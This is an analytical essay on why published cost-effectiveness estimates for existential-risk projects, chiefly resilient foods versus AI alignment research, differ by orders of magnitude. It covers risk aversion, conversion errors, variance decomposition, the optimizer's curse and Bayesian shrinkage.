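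AI could also increase the value of defences against human attackers. A commenter on the forum post *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* argued that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to making biological weapons, so projects that guard against them look much better if AI supplies that knowledge. But the same discussion includes a warning that people can nearly always find a way in which AI leaves their existing work useful, when they should be asking whether other work would now do much more good.

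### Three kinds of risk aversion

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy separates three attitudes that people often call risk aversion: wanting to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, wanting to avoid wasting one's own money or doing harm, and distrusting options with unknown probabilities. She found that campaigns to free hens from cages remain cost-effective under nearly every reasonable version of these attitudes.

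The first two attitudes can lead donors to opposite decisions about existential risk. The misalignment project slightly lowers the overall chance of extinction, so a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes has more reason to fund it than a risk-neutral donor. But it has a 98% chance of doing no good, which will put off a donor who wants to make a difference. One profile in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* multiplies harm by five. The project's score is then 1.89 − 5 × 0.81 = −2.2, and any multiplier above 2.3 makes the score negative.

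Distrust of unknown probabilities counts against alignment research, because its tractability is largely a guess, and also against resilient foods, because their conversion factor is equally uncertain.

A common reply to the second attitude is that donors should judge all their projects together. Suppose a funder supports 100 independent projects like this one, and helpful and harmful effects of equal size cancel out. The whole set then has about a 63% chance of doing more good than harm and about a 15% chance of doing more harm than good. Even with harm multiplied by five, the set has a slightly positive score, so a funder who would reject each project separately would accept all 100 together. This reasoning works only if the projects fail for different reasons. If they all speed up dangerous AI in the same way, funding more of them doesn't spread the risk.

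Vasco Grilo raised a different objection when the fund launched. Campaigns for hens change how much land farmers use, which could help or harm enormous numbers of ants and termites. If harm counts for more than benefit, almost any project could look worse than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities replied that it leaves out such indirect effects because it cannot yet estimate them consistently for every cause. That is a reasonable limit for a working model, but it makes the scores for harm-averse donors depend on which harms the modellers chose to include.

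### Lives saved today and the size of later generations

Most of these calculations treat extinction prevention as special because its benefits continue for as long as humanity lasts. Alexandrie and Eden argue that in standard population models, other ways of doing good can have lasting benefits too. If each generation's size is proportional to the previous generation's, increasing today's population by 1% makes every later generation 1% larger. This adds as many future people as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

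At $3,500 a life, a billion dollars given to a malaria charity saves about 286,000 people, or 0.0036% of a population of eight billion. If that increase in population lasts, it is worth as much as removing 0.36 basis points of extinction risk. This is about seven times Open Philanthropy's bar for its last grant, but about a fiftieth of the alignment model's 19 basis points. On these numbers, malaria nets are more cost-effective than some work on existential risk, but less cost-effective than the average estimate for alignment research.

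The main reply is that the increase may not last. Parents may have fewer children when more survive, and limits on land or resources may return the population to the size it would have reached anyway. If the increase shrinks by 5% each generation, the average benefit over 1,000 generations is only about 2% of the initial benefit, compared with 64% over 20 generations. The argument is therefore stronger for people who expect humanity's future to be short.

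Whether population losses persist also affects the choice between resilient foods and alignment research. If the population stays proportionally smaller, a food shortfall that kills 500 million people out of eight billion destroys about 6% of far-future potential, even if civilization never comes close to collapse. Sandberg's estimate of this loss is 0.03%. Replacing it with 6% would raise the E model's value for preparing for smaller shortfalls from 15 to about 3,200 basis points per billion dollars. Most of that increase disappears if the population recovers within a few generations, as it may when survivors have more land and food per person.

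## Why published estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Published estimates range from less than a millionth of a basis point per billion dollars to several thousand basis points per billion dollars, a spread of almost ten orders of magnitude. Multiplying a share of the future per dollar by 10¹³ (10⁹ dollars × 10⁴ basis points) gives basis points per billion dollars.

| Estimate | Published or reworked figure | Conversion | Basis points per billion dollars |
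|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest risk | 1% of a 0.00016% risk for $250 billion | 0.016 × 0.01 ÷ 250 | 0.0000006 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | 1% of a 2% risk for $250 billion | 200 × 0.01 ÷ 250 | 0.008 |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | $200 trillion per world saved | 10,000 ÷ 200,000 | 0.05 |
| Climate Change Fund | 2,340 tonnes of emissions avoided per dollar; 0.273 basis points per trillion tonnes | 2.34 × 0.273 | 0.64 |
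| Grantmakers' rules of thumb | $1 billion to $100 million per basis point | 1 ÷ 1 to 1 ÷ 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| Buhl's resilient-food pilots | $260 million per basis point | 1 ÷ 0.26 | 4 |
| Alignment research, average inputs | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² per dollar | × 10¹³ | 19 |
| Resilient foods, E model | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar | × 10¹³ | 1,300 |
| Resilient foods, S model | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar | × 10¹³ | 3,700 |

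The climate figure comes from Vasco Grilo's *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (2022). Founders Pledge, which advises its members on charitable giving, does not present the fund as a top bet for reducing existential risk. Grilo also collected six funding thresholds, including Open Philanthropy's and Zhang's, with a median of 2.2 basis points per billion.

Conversion errors add to the confusion. Denkenberger and colleagues converted 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar to 500 basis points per billion dollars instead of 2,000. They may have taken the two figures from different models. The geometric mean of the ends of the S model's published range is about 630 basis points per billion, close to the 500, while the E model's is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, close to the 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo converted the E model's range to 30 to 80,000 basis points per billion, when it should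 be 300 to 8,000.

### Prices, margins and averages

The rules of thumb are only prices people would pay. Open Philanthropy's figure of 0.05 came from an estimate of what research on faster responses to new pathogens would do, although it looks like a price too. Ajeya Cotra, who presented the figure, said Open Philanthropy meant it to be conservative.

A commenter on Grilo's post argued that the 0.05 describes the last grant a funder will ever make, while the higher thresholds describe grants today. Grilo thought the gap existed mainly because 0.05 was an underestimate. The commenter wanted funders to use the lower threshold for urgent work, because if they will eventually pay for a long-lasting project anyway, paying now buys extra years of protection.

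The food figures are averages over a whole programme, but the alignment figure is for the next dollar after $3 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the S model's average of 3,700 corresponds to about 80,000 for a dollar given when the field has spent $1 million, and about 800 for the 100 millionth dollar. Estimates from the same model can therefore differ a hundredfold depending on which dollar they measure, even when there is no disagreement about the facts.

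An estimate's mean and median can also differ by orders of magnitude. The climate fund's mean is 0.64 basis points per billion, but its median is 0.006. The assumed cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions ranges from $0.0001 to $10, and the few draws with very low costs account for nearly all of the mean. Grilo suspected that this mean was too high. The result would be about 0.009 using Founders Pledge's own "optimistic" figure of 31 tonnes per dollar for one of the charities it supports.

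For alignment research, the average inputs give 19, while the midpoint of the published range is 4.5.

### Partial losses and deliberate caution

The ALLFED survey asked how far a nuclear war would reduce "the potential of humanity". An answer of 7% could mean that every such war reduces that potential by 7%, or that one war in fourteen destroys all of it. Only the second would count under Zhang's stricter definition of existential risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count only extinction and irreversible collapse, so their figures leave out smaller permanent losses.

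Millett and Snyder-Beattie deliberately chose some low inputs. They call their 1-in-10,000 chance that a laboratory pandemic becomes existential an "excessively conservative guess", and they warn that models based on past events miss the main future danger, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. The astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's chance of extinction at about 50%, largely because of such technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not use this figure because they considered it too contentious, while Denkenberger and colleagues used it to set the upper bound on total existential risk in their alignment model.

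The health programme would score only 0.2 even with Rees's 50% as the biological risk, so a cautious estimate of the danger can't explain why it scores so far below alignment research.

### How much of a risk money removes

Most of the gap comes from a different input, as splitting three of the estimates into two factors makes clear.

| Estimate | Risk to the future | Share removed by $100 million | Basis points per billion dollars |
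|---|---|---|---|
| Health systems, highest risk | 2% | 0.0004% | 0.008 |
| Alignment research | 5.7% | 0.33% | 19 |
| Resilient foods, S model, nuclear war only | 5.0% | 29% | 1,500 |

The risks differ by less than a factor of three, but the shares removed differ by a factor of about 70,000.

Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from comparing a broad government programme with targeted research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think there are probably far cheaper ways to reduce the most extreme risks. For example, they compare the tiny staff supporting the biological weapons treaty with the chemical weapons treaty's enforcement organisation, which had a budget of about $77 million in 2017. If a biological counterpart cost the same every year for a century and also removed 1% of a 2% risk, it would score 0.26, about 32 times as high as the health programme but still far below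 alignment research.

The difference between the estimates for alignment research and food research is partly real, because food research has had far less money. But the estimates also measure different things, one the effect of spending $100 million and the other the effect of doubling a field's work. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the biases in two such different models won't cancel out.

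The clearest disagreement is between Buhl's estimate of 4 and ALLFED's estimate of 1,300 to 3,700. They differ mostly on how much of humanity's future a nuclear war puts at risk.

### What makes the alignment range so wide

The published range for alignment research alone spans a factor of 500, from 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted the model behind it from earlier work, so they did not test which of its inputs matter most, but their published ranges are enough for a rough answer.

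When a model multiplies independent inputs, the variances of their logarithms add up. For a lognormal input, the log-variance is:

(ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29)²

Tractability runs from 0.1% to 10%, a ratio of 100, whose natural log is 4.61. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the log-variance of tractability is (4.61 ÷ 3.29)² = 1.96.

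| Input | 95th ÷ 5th percentile | Log-variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability (bad outcomes averted by doubling all work) | 100 | 1.96 | 55% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe | see below | 0.61 | 17% |
| Eventual number of researchers | 11 | 0.54 | 15% |
| Researchers gained for each one added | 6.7 | 0.33 | 9% |
| Cost of a career | 3.3 | 0.13 | 4% |
| Whole estimate | 500 | 3.57 | 100% |

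The chance of catastrophe has no published range because the model averages two methods of estimating it. Its log-variance of 0.61 is what remains after subtracting those of the other inputs from the total. Either method alone would have a log-variance of about 1, but averaging two separate estimates narrows the spread. The figure for the number of researchers is also approximate, because the model gives that input a normal distribution.

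Tractability accounts for more than half of the uncertainty. Measuring it exactly would shrink the 500-fold range to about 65-fold, while knowing the exact chance of catastrophe would shrink it only to about 290-fold.

### What makes the food range so wide

The same formula gives these log-variances for the resilient-food models:

| Input | S model | E model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.37 | 0.49 |
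| Years for which preparation stays useful | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Chance of nuclear war | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Future lost in a nuclear war | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Share of that loss prevented | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Future lost in a shortfall | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of that loss prevented | 1.2 | 0.35 |

These columns can't be summed, because the models add the benefit in a nuclear war to the benefit in smaller shortfalls. An input therefore matters only as much as the benefit it helps calculate. Shortfalls account for about 1% of the E model's value, so the 2.0 for their effect on the future hardly matters. They account for more than half of the S model's value, so the 4.8 matters a great deal.

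Denkenberger and colleagues ran their own importance analysis, which orders the inputs by their rank correlation with the results across the draws. Like the table, it shows that the S model is most sensitive to the loss from a 10% shortfall and the E model to the chance of nuclear war.

Their captions give example scores of 0.43 for the S model and 0.74 for the E model, apparently the highest in each. These scores are rank correlations, so the captions are wrong to describe 0.43 as meaning that 43% of draws show an association. The square of a rank correlation roughly indicates how much of the spread an input explains, which would be 18% in the S model and 55% in the E model. In the table, the E model's five inputs for nuclear war add up to 2.7, and the chance of war makes up 63% of that, which is similar to the 55%.

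With a total of 2.7, the E model's results should cover a 230-fold range. The published range, 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, is only 27-fold, narrower than the 75-fold range for the chance of war alone. Fixing the chance of war at its average of 0.5% gives 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is nearly the published range. Denkenberger and colleagues ran the model with a separate distribution for each future year and averaged the runs, which may have removed most of the uncertainty about war.

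The E model's published 97% confidence that spending on food resilience is more cost-effective than alignment research seems to account for uncertainty about the chance of war. A rough calculation with lognormal distributions gives about 97% when that chance is uncertain and more than 99% when it is fixed.

### The estimate most worth narrowing

The log-variance of a ratio of two independent estimates is the sum of their log-variances. In the E model, food contributes 2.7 and alignment research 3.6, for a total of 6.3. The largest single part is the tractability of alignment, at 2.0, followed by the chance of nuclear war, at 1.7. The cost-effectiveness ratio of food to alignment research spans about a 3,900-fold range. Knowing the exact tractability of alignment would reduce that range to about 950-fold, and knowing the exact chance of nuclear war would reduce it to about 1,100-fold.

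The answer for the S model is less certain. Its published food range has a log-variance of 4.4. If the loss from smaller shortfalls explains 18% of that, the loss contributes 0.8, less than half of tractability's 2.0. But if someone rejects the S model's high estimate for smaller shortfalls and counts only nuclear war, the chance of war contributes the most, at 3.1. Much of that 3.1 comes from very low draws, down to one war in 17,000 years, which have little effect on the average.

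Tractability is therefore the most useful single estimate to narrow. It also affects every comparison with alignment research, including those with pandemic defences and backup industry, whereas the chance of nuclear war matters mainly for the comparison with food resilience.

This split covers only uncertainty within the models. Denkenberger and colleagues think there is more uncertainty about the underlying theory, such as whether anyone can predict effects on the distant future.

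Narrowing the range for tractability from 100-fold to tenfold would reduce the range for alignment research from 500-fold to about 120-fold. The effect on the ranking would depend on where the new range lay. If tractability were 10% instead of 3%, food's published average lead would fall from 20-fold to 6-fold in the S model and from 10-fold to 3-fold in the E model. At the 100 millionth dollar, the leads would fall from 6-fold to 1.8-fold and from 4-fold to 1.2-fold, respectively. If tractability were 0.1%, all four leads would be thirty times as large as published.

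## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Donors who fund the project with the highest estimate will usually achieve less than they expect, even if nobody has biased the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect.

Suppose three projects would each remove 20 basis points of risk per billion dollars, and an analyst's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three errors averages 0.85 standard deviations, or 8.5 basis points, above zero. A donor who picks the top project would therefore expect 28.5 on average and get 20. With thirty equally good projects, the donor would expect about 40.

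The problem shrinks as the projects' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper covers three projects whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gaps are one standard deviation (true values of 10, 20 and 30), the donor picks the best project 73% of the time and still expects 5.4 basis points too much. If the gaps are three standard deviations, the donor picks the best project 98% of the time and the excess is only 0.7 basis points. The original paper gave less than half the correct excess for the smaller gaps.

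The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the expected payoff too optimistic but doesn't mean the donor has chosen badly. That is true if all the estimates are equally uncertain, because the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet. If some estimates are much more uncertain than others, picking the highest favours the projects that people know least about.

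In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing among thirty imaginary charities using imperfect estimates. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the "well-evidenced" half and 200 for the "speculative" half. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Always funding the top well-evidenced charity saved nearly twice as many lives as always funding the top speculative one, although the two groups were equally good on average.

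### Wide ranges and high averages

The models have a related problem. Their results roughly follow lognormal distributions, in which a few very high draws pull the mean above the median:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the result's natural logarithm. The table applies this to the published ranges for resilient foods and alignment research.

| Estimate | 95th ÷ 5th percentile | σ | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the top 5% of draws |
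|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, S model | 1,000 | 2.1 | 9 | 68% |
| Alignment research | 500 | 1.9 | 6 | 60% |
| Resilient foods, E model | 30 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 27% |

Admitting more uncertainty can therefore make a project look better. If Sandberg had kept the same median but given a 1,000-fold range instead of a 30-fold one, the E model's mean would be about five times as high, even with no new information about food.

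The S model gives the larger published lead over alignment research (20 to 1, against 10 to 1 in the E model) but the lower confidence that food is better (92% against 97%). This is because a small chance of very high cost-effectiveness raises the ratio of means much more than it raises the confidence figure. The midpoint of the S model's range is about 630 basis points per billion dollars, less than half the E model's 1,500. Denkenberger and colleagues say the S model's mean is high partly because of such a chance. They think the confidence figures are probably more robust than the ratios of means.

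The two measures can favour different options. Suppose project A has a median of 100 and the S model's spread, while project B has a median of 200 and the E model's spread. B does better in 62% of draws, but A's mean is 2.7 times B's. A donor who trusts the top of A's range should fund A. If the top of that range is high mainly because the modeller couldn't rule anything out, B may be the better choice. The confidence figure is less sensitive to extreme draws, but it doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

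Large leads can also arise by chance. Suppose food and alignment research were equally cost-effective, and the S model and alignment ranges correctly described how far such estimates fall from the true values. One would then look at least six times as cost-effective as the other about half the time, at least 20 times 29% of the time, and at least 100 times 10% of the time.

### Giving an estimate only part of its weight

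Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such numbers at face value in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, which he co-founded. One of his examples is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. He describes a beer-rating site that corrects for this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average, to each beer's real ones. Three 5-star reviews then give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

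Karnofsky proposed doing the same for charities. The donor starts with a prior, which is a belief about how good projects of this kind usually are, and moves from there towards the new estimate. The weight on the estimate is:

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

τ is how widely the true values of projects vary, and σ is the typical error of the estimate, both in natural log units. The rest of the weight, 1 − w, goes to the prior. Statisticians call this Bayesian shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler recommend the same formula as a cure for the optimizer's curse.

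If τ = 1 and σ = 2.1, as in the S model, the weight is 1 ÷ 5.41, or about 0.18. A project that looks 100 times as good as a typical one should then count as only 100^0.18, or about 2.3 times as good. The same applies to a hundredfold lead of one project over another if both estimates have this error and both projects share the prior. The result depends heavily on τ:

| τ | Range containing 90% of projects | Weight on the estimate | What remains of a hundredfold lead |
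|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 27-fold | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 720-fold | 0.48 | 9 |
| 3 | 19,000-fold | 0.67 | 22 |

The next table applies the same shrinkage to the midpoints of the published ranges, using one prior for all three estimates. The values are in basis points per billion dollars.

| Prior | Alignment research | Food, S model | Food, E model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 630 | 1,500 |
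| Typical project 1, τ = 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 35 |
| Typical project 1, τ = 2 | 2.2 | 21 | 330 |
| Typical project 100, τ = 1 | 51 | 140 | 380 |

Food stays ahead in every row, but with τ = 1 its lead in the S model falls from 140-fold to between two- and threefold. Food keeps more of its lead in the E model because that model's range is so narrow. The published range may be too narrow, since it seems to omit most of the uncertainty about the chance of nuclear war. Including that uncertainty lowers the E model's figure from 35 to about 7. Shrinkage lowers an estimate less when its stated range is narrow, so it works only if modellers are honest about their errors.

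Shrinkage also nearly removes the gap between means and medians. With τ = 1, no mean in the table is more than about 1.5 times its median.

The usual shortcut is to multiply an optimistic estimate by a cautious-looking figure such as 10%. Karnofsky objects that the size of this discount isn't tied to how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. In his most extreme example, an action is claimed to be worth X standard deviations more than a typical one, and the estimate's error is also X. The claim should then count for X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 counts for about 0.1 and a claim of 100 for about 0.01. Larger claims count for less here only because he assumes that the error grows with the claim. In the log version with a fixed error, larger claims still count for more, though not by much. With τ = 1 and σ = 2.1, a thousandfold advantage shrinks to 3.6-fold and a millionfold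 one to 13-fold.

### Which prior?

GiveWell admits that no group of projects is the obvious source for the prior. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. The problem is worse for existential risk, because nobody has ever measured how much any project reduced it.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study the problem at Meta, which can run many online experiments and learn from earlier ones how large effects usually are. Even with this much data, they warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when analysts have selected the experiments with the best results.

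David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the prior's spread can change the result. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for $260. If they differ ten-thousandfold, the typical cost is $4,500.

A narrow prior can also rule out exceptional projects before anyone evaluates them. If τ = 1, only about two projects in a million are at least 100 times as good as a typical one, compared with about one in a hundred if τ = 2. Smallpox eradication was vastly better than ordinary spending, so a prior that makes such successes almost impossible is probably too narrow.

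Ord agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought the formula's bell-shaped priors were wrong for some of the cases under discussion, including the extreme one. Even ordinary health programmes don't fit a lognormal curve exactly, he wrote, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Ord also separated the goal of doing the most expected good from the method of calculating it, and saw Karnofsky's argument as a criticism of unadjusted numbers only. Karnofsky replied that Giving What We Can, the charity group Ord was speaking for, still seemed to rely on such numbers in its recommendations.

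Karnofsky himself does not recommend the formula for most decisions. He trusts his intuition to draw on more information than he could write down, though he concedes that people can use gut feeling to justify conclusions they already favour. This is a serious weakness when comparing two speculative causes, because someone who already favours either alignment research or food resilience will find a high estimate for the other implausible.

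Some of the inputs have already been adjusted in this way. The S model's probability of nuclear war, for example, already accounts for the decades without one. Shrinking the whole result again could count the same evidence twice. Errors that two estimates share also distort a ranking less than independent errors do, so a correction that assumes independence will be too strong.

Shrinkage also applies to alignment research, even though it is the more familiar cause, because its estimate has nearly as wide a range as the S model's and its tractability figure is a guess. If the prior comes from ordinary charity, both causes lose most of their apparent advantage over well-tested charities. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* adds that uncertainty grows with time, so a Bayesian may give less weight to effects further in the future. The value of both causes in these models depends almost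 entirely on such effects.

### Authors who work in the field

People tend to join a field because they think it is unusually valuable, so those who later estimate its value are already selected for a high opinion of it. Suppose many researchers independently estimate the value of food preparation and are typically off by a factor of three. If only the most optimistic quarter go to work on it, the typical estimate within the field will be about four times too high, even if everyone is honest.

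ALLFED members gave half of the S model's survey replies. Denkenberger and colleagues expect these members to overrate food preparation and to understate their uncertainty. Understated uncertainty makes shrinkage less effective, because an estimate with too narrow a range gets too much weight.

Alignment research was selected in a similar way. People interested in AI safety built the original calculator. Denkenberger and colleagues then chose alignment as the benchmark because researchers on existential risk already considered it a top priority, so its high estimate had already come out ahead in an earlier comparison. It isn't clear which of the two estimates selection inflates more.

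Estimates by outsiders are a partial check. Buhl's figure for resilient-food pilots, 4 basis points per billion dollars, is far below the midpoint of the S model's range. Averaging the two with equal weight on a log scale gives about 50 basis points per billion dollars. But Buhl made the estimate quickly and incorporated comments from ALLFED, so the two are not equally thorough or fully independent. GiveWell reported in 2011 that the more it investigated an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

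### What donors can do about it

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, finds that the best correction for selection depends on the decision-maker's objective. A donor choosing between two grants mainly needs to know which is more cost-effective. Inflated estimates do more harm when the donor is deciding how much to give, because that also depends on how cost-effective each grant is.

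Suppose $100 million of alignment research would remove 1.9 basis points of risk. The same money spent on food has a 10% chance of removing 10 basis points and a 90% chance of removing 0.5, an average of 1.45. Without more information, the donor should fund alignment. If a study could first show which figure for food is correct, the donor would fund food only if it were 10, and could expect to remove 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.9 ≈ 2.7 basis points. If returns are proportional to spending, the study would be worth up to about $30 million of the budget.

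Real studies provide much less information. A pilot plant can show what a food costs, but not whether civilization would recover from a famine. Knowing the exact cost of the programme would narrow the S model's range only from 1,000-fold to about 750-fold. Denkenberger and colleagues also put pilot projects last among the research that would make the comparison more reliable, below theoretical work, other methods of comparing risks, and better surveys. They still see the high value of the next dollar spent on food as a reason to spend some money finding out whether more spending is justified.

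**Discounting extreme simulations.** Rethink Priorities' upside-sceptical profiles give little weight to a fund's best simulated results. If the three estimates are lognormal and a donor ignores everything above the 97.5th percentile, the published average leads of 20 and 10 become 17 and 16. With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, they become 16 and 18, so the E model's lead is now larger. Rethink Priorities calls its own threshold a judgement call and says a different one would have changed its results. The method also discards real successes, which is a serious drawback in a field where most of the benefit may come from a few of them.

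In the example of three equally good projects, splitting the money equally between the two with the highest estimates reduces the expected disappointment from 8.5 basis points to about 4, and splitting it equally among all three removes it. But if the true values are 10, 20 and 30, an equal split among all three achieves 20, while funding the project with the highest estimate achieves more than 24 on average. Spreading money makes sense when returns diminish or when the projects could fail for different reasons. Inflated estimates are a poor reason to do it, because a donor can lower their expectations without changing the grant.

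For future work, Denkenberger and colleagues suggest structured expert elicitation using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They also suggest testing the experts with an index that compares how well people distinguish different cases with how consistently they judge the same case.

Adding experts helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If eight estimates each have σ = 2.1, with τ = 1 and independent errors, their average should get a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.18 for a single estimate. If the experts share half of the error variance, perhaps because they all read the same early papers, the weight falls to 0.29. A better survey would therefore include people from outside both fields and report their answers separately from the insiders'.

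According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because it believes its scrutiny of charities already reduces the effect. It does multiply its estimate for deworming by 0.13, because most of the claimed benefit rests on follow-ups to a single experiment. Titotal thinks adding a full correction on top would be a mistake, because both adjustments allow for the chance that a trial result was lucky. But titotal suspects that when two charities have had equal scrutiny, GiveWell still favours the more uncertain one.

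Applying a 0.13 multiplier to food alone would lower its published average leads over AI alignment from 20 and 10 times to 2.6 and 1.3 times, but applying it to both causes would leave the leads unchanged. Neither cause has had a first experiment of the kind that GiveWell discounts, so there is little reason to apply the multiplier to only one.
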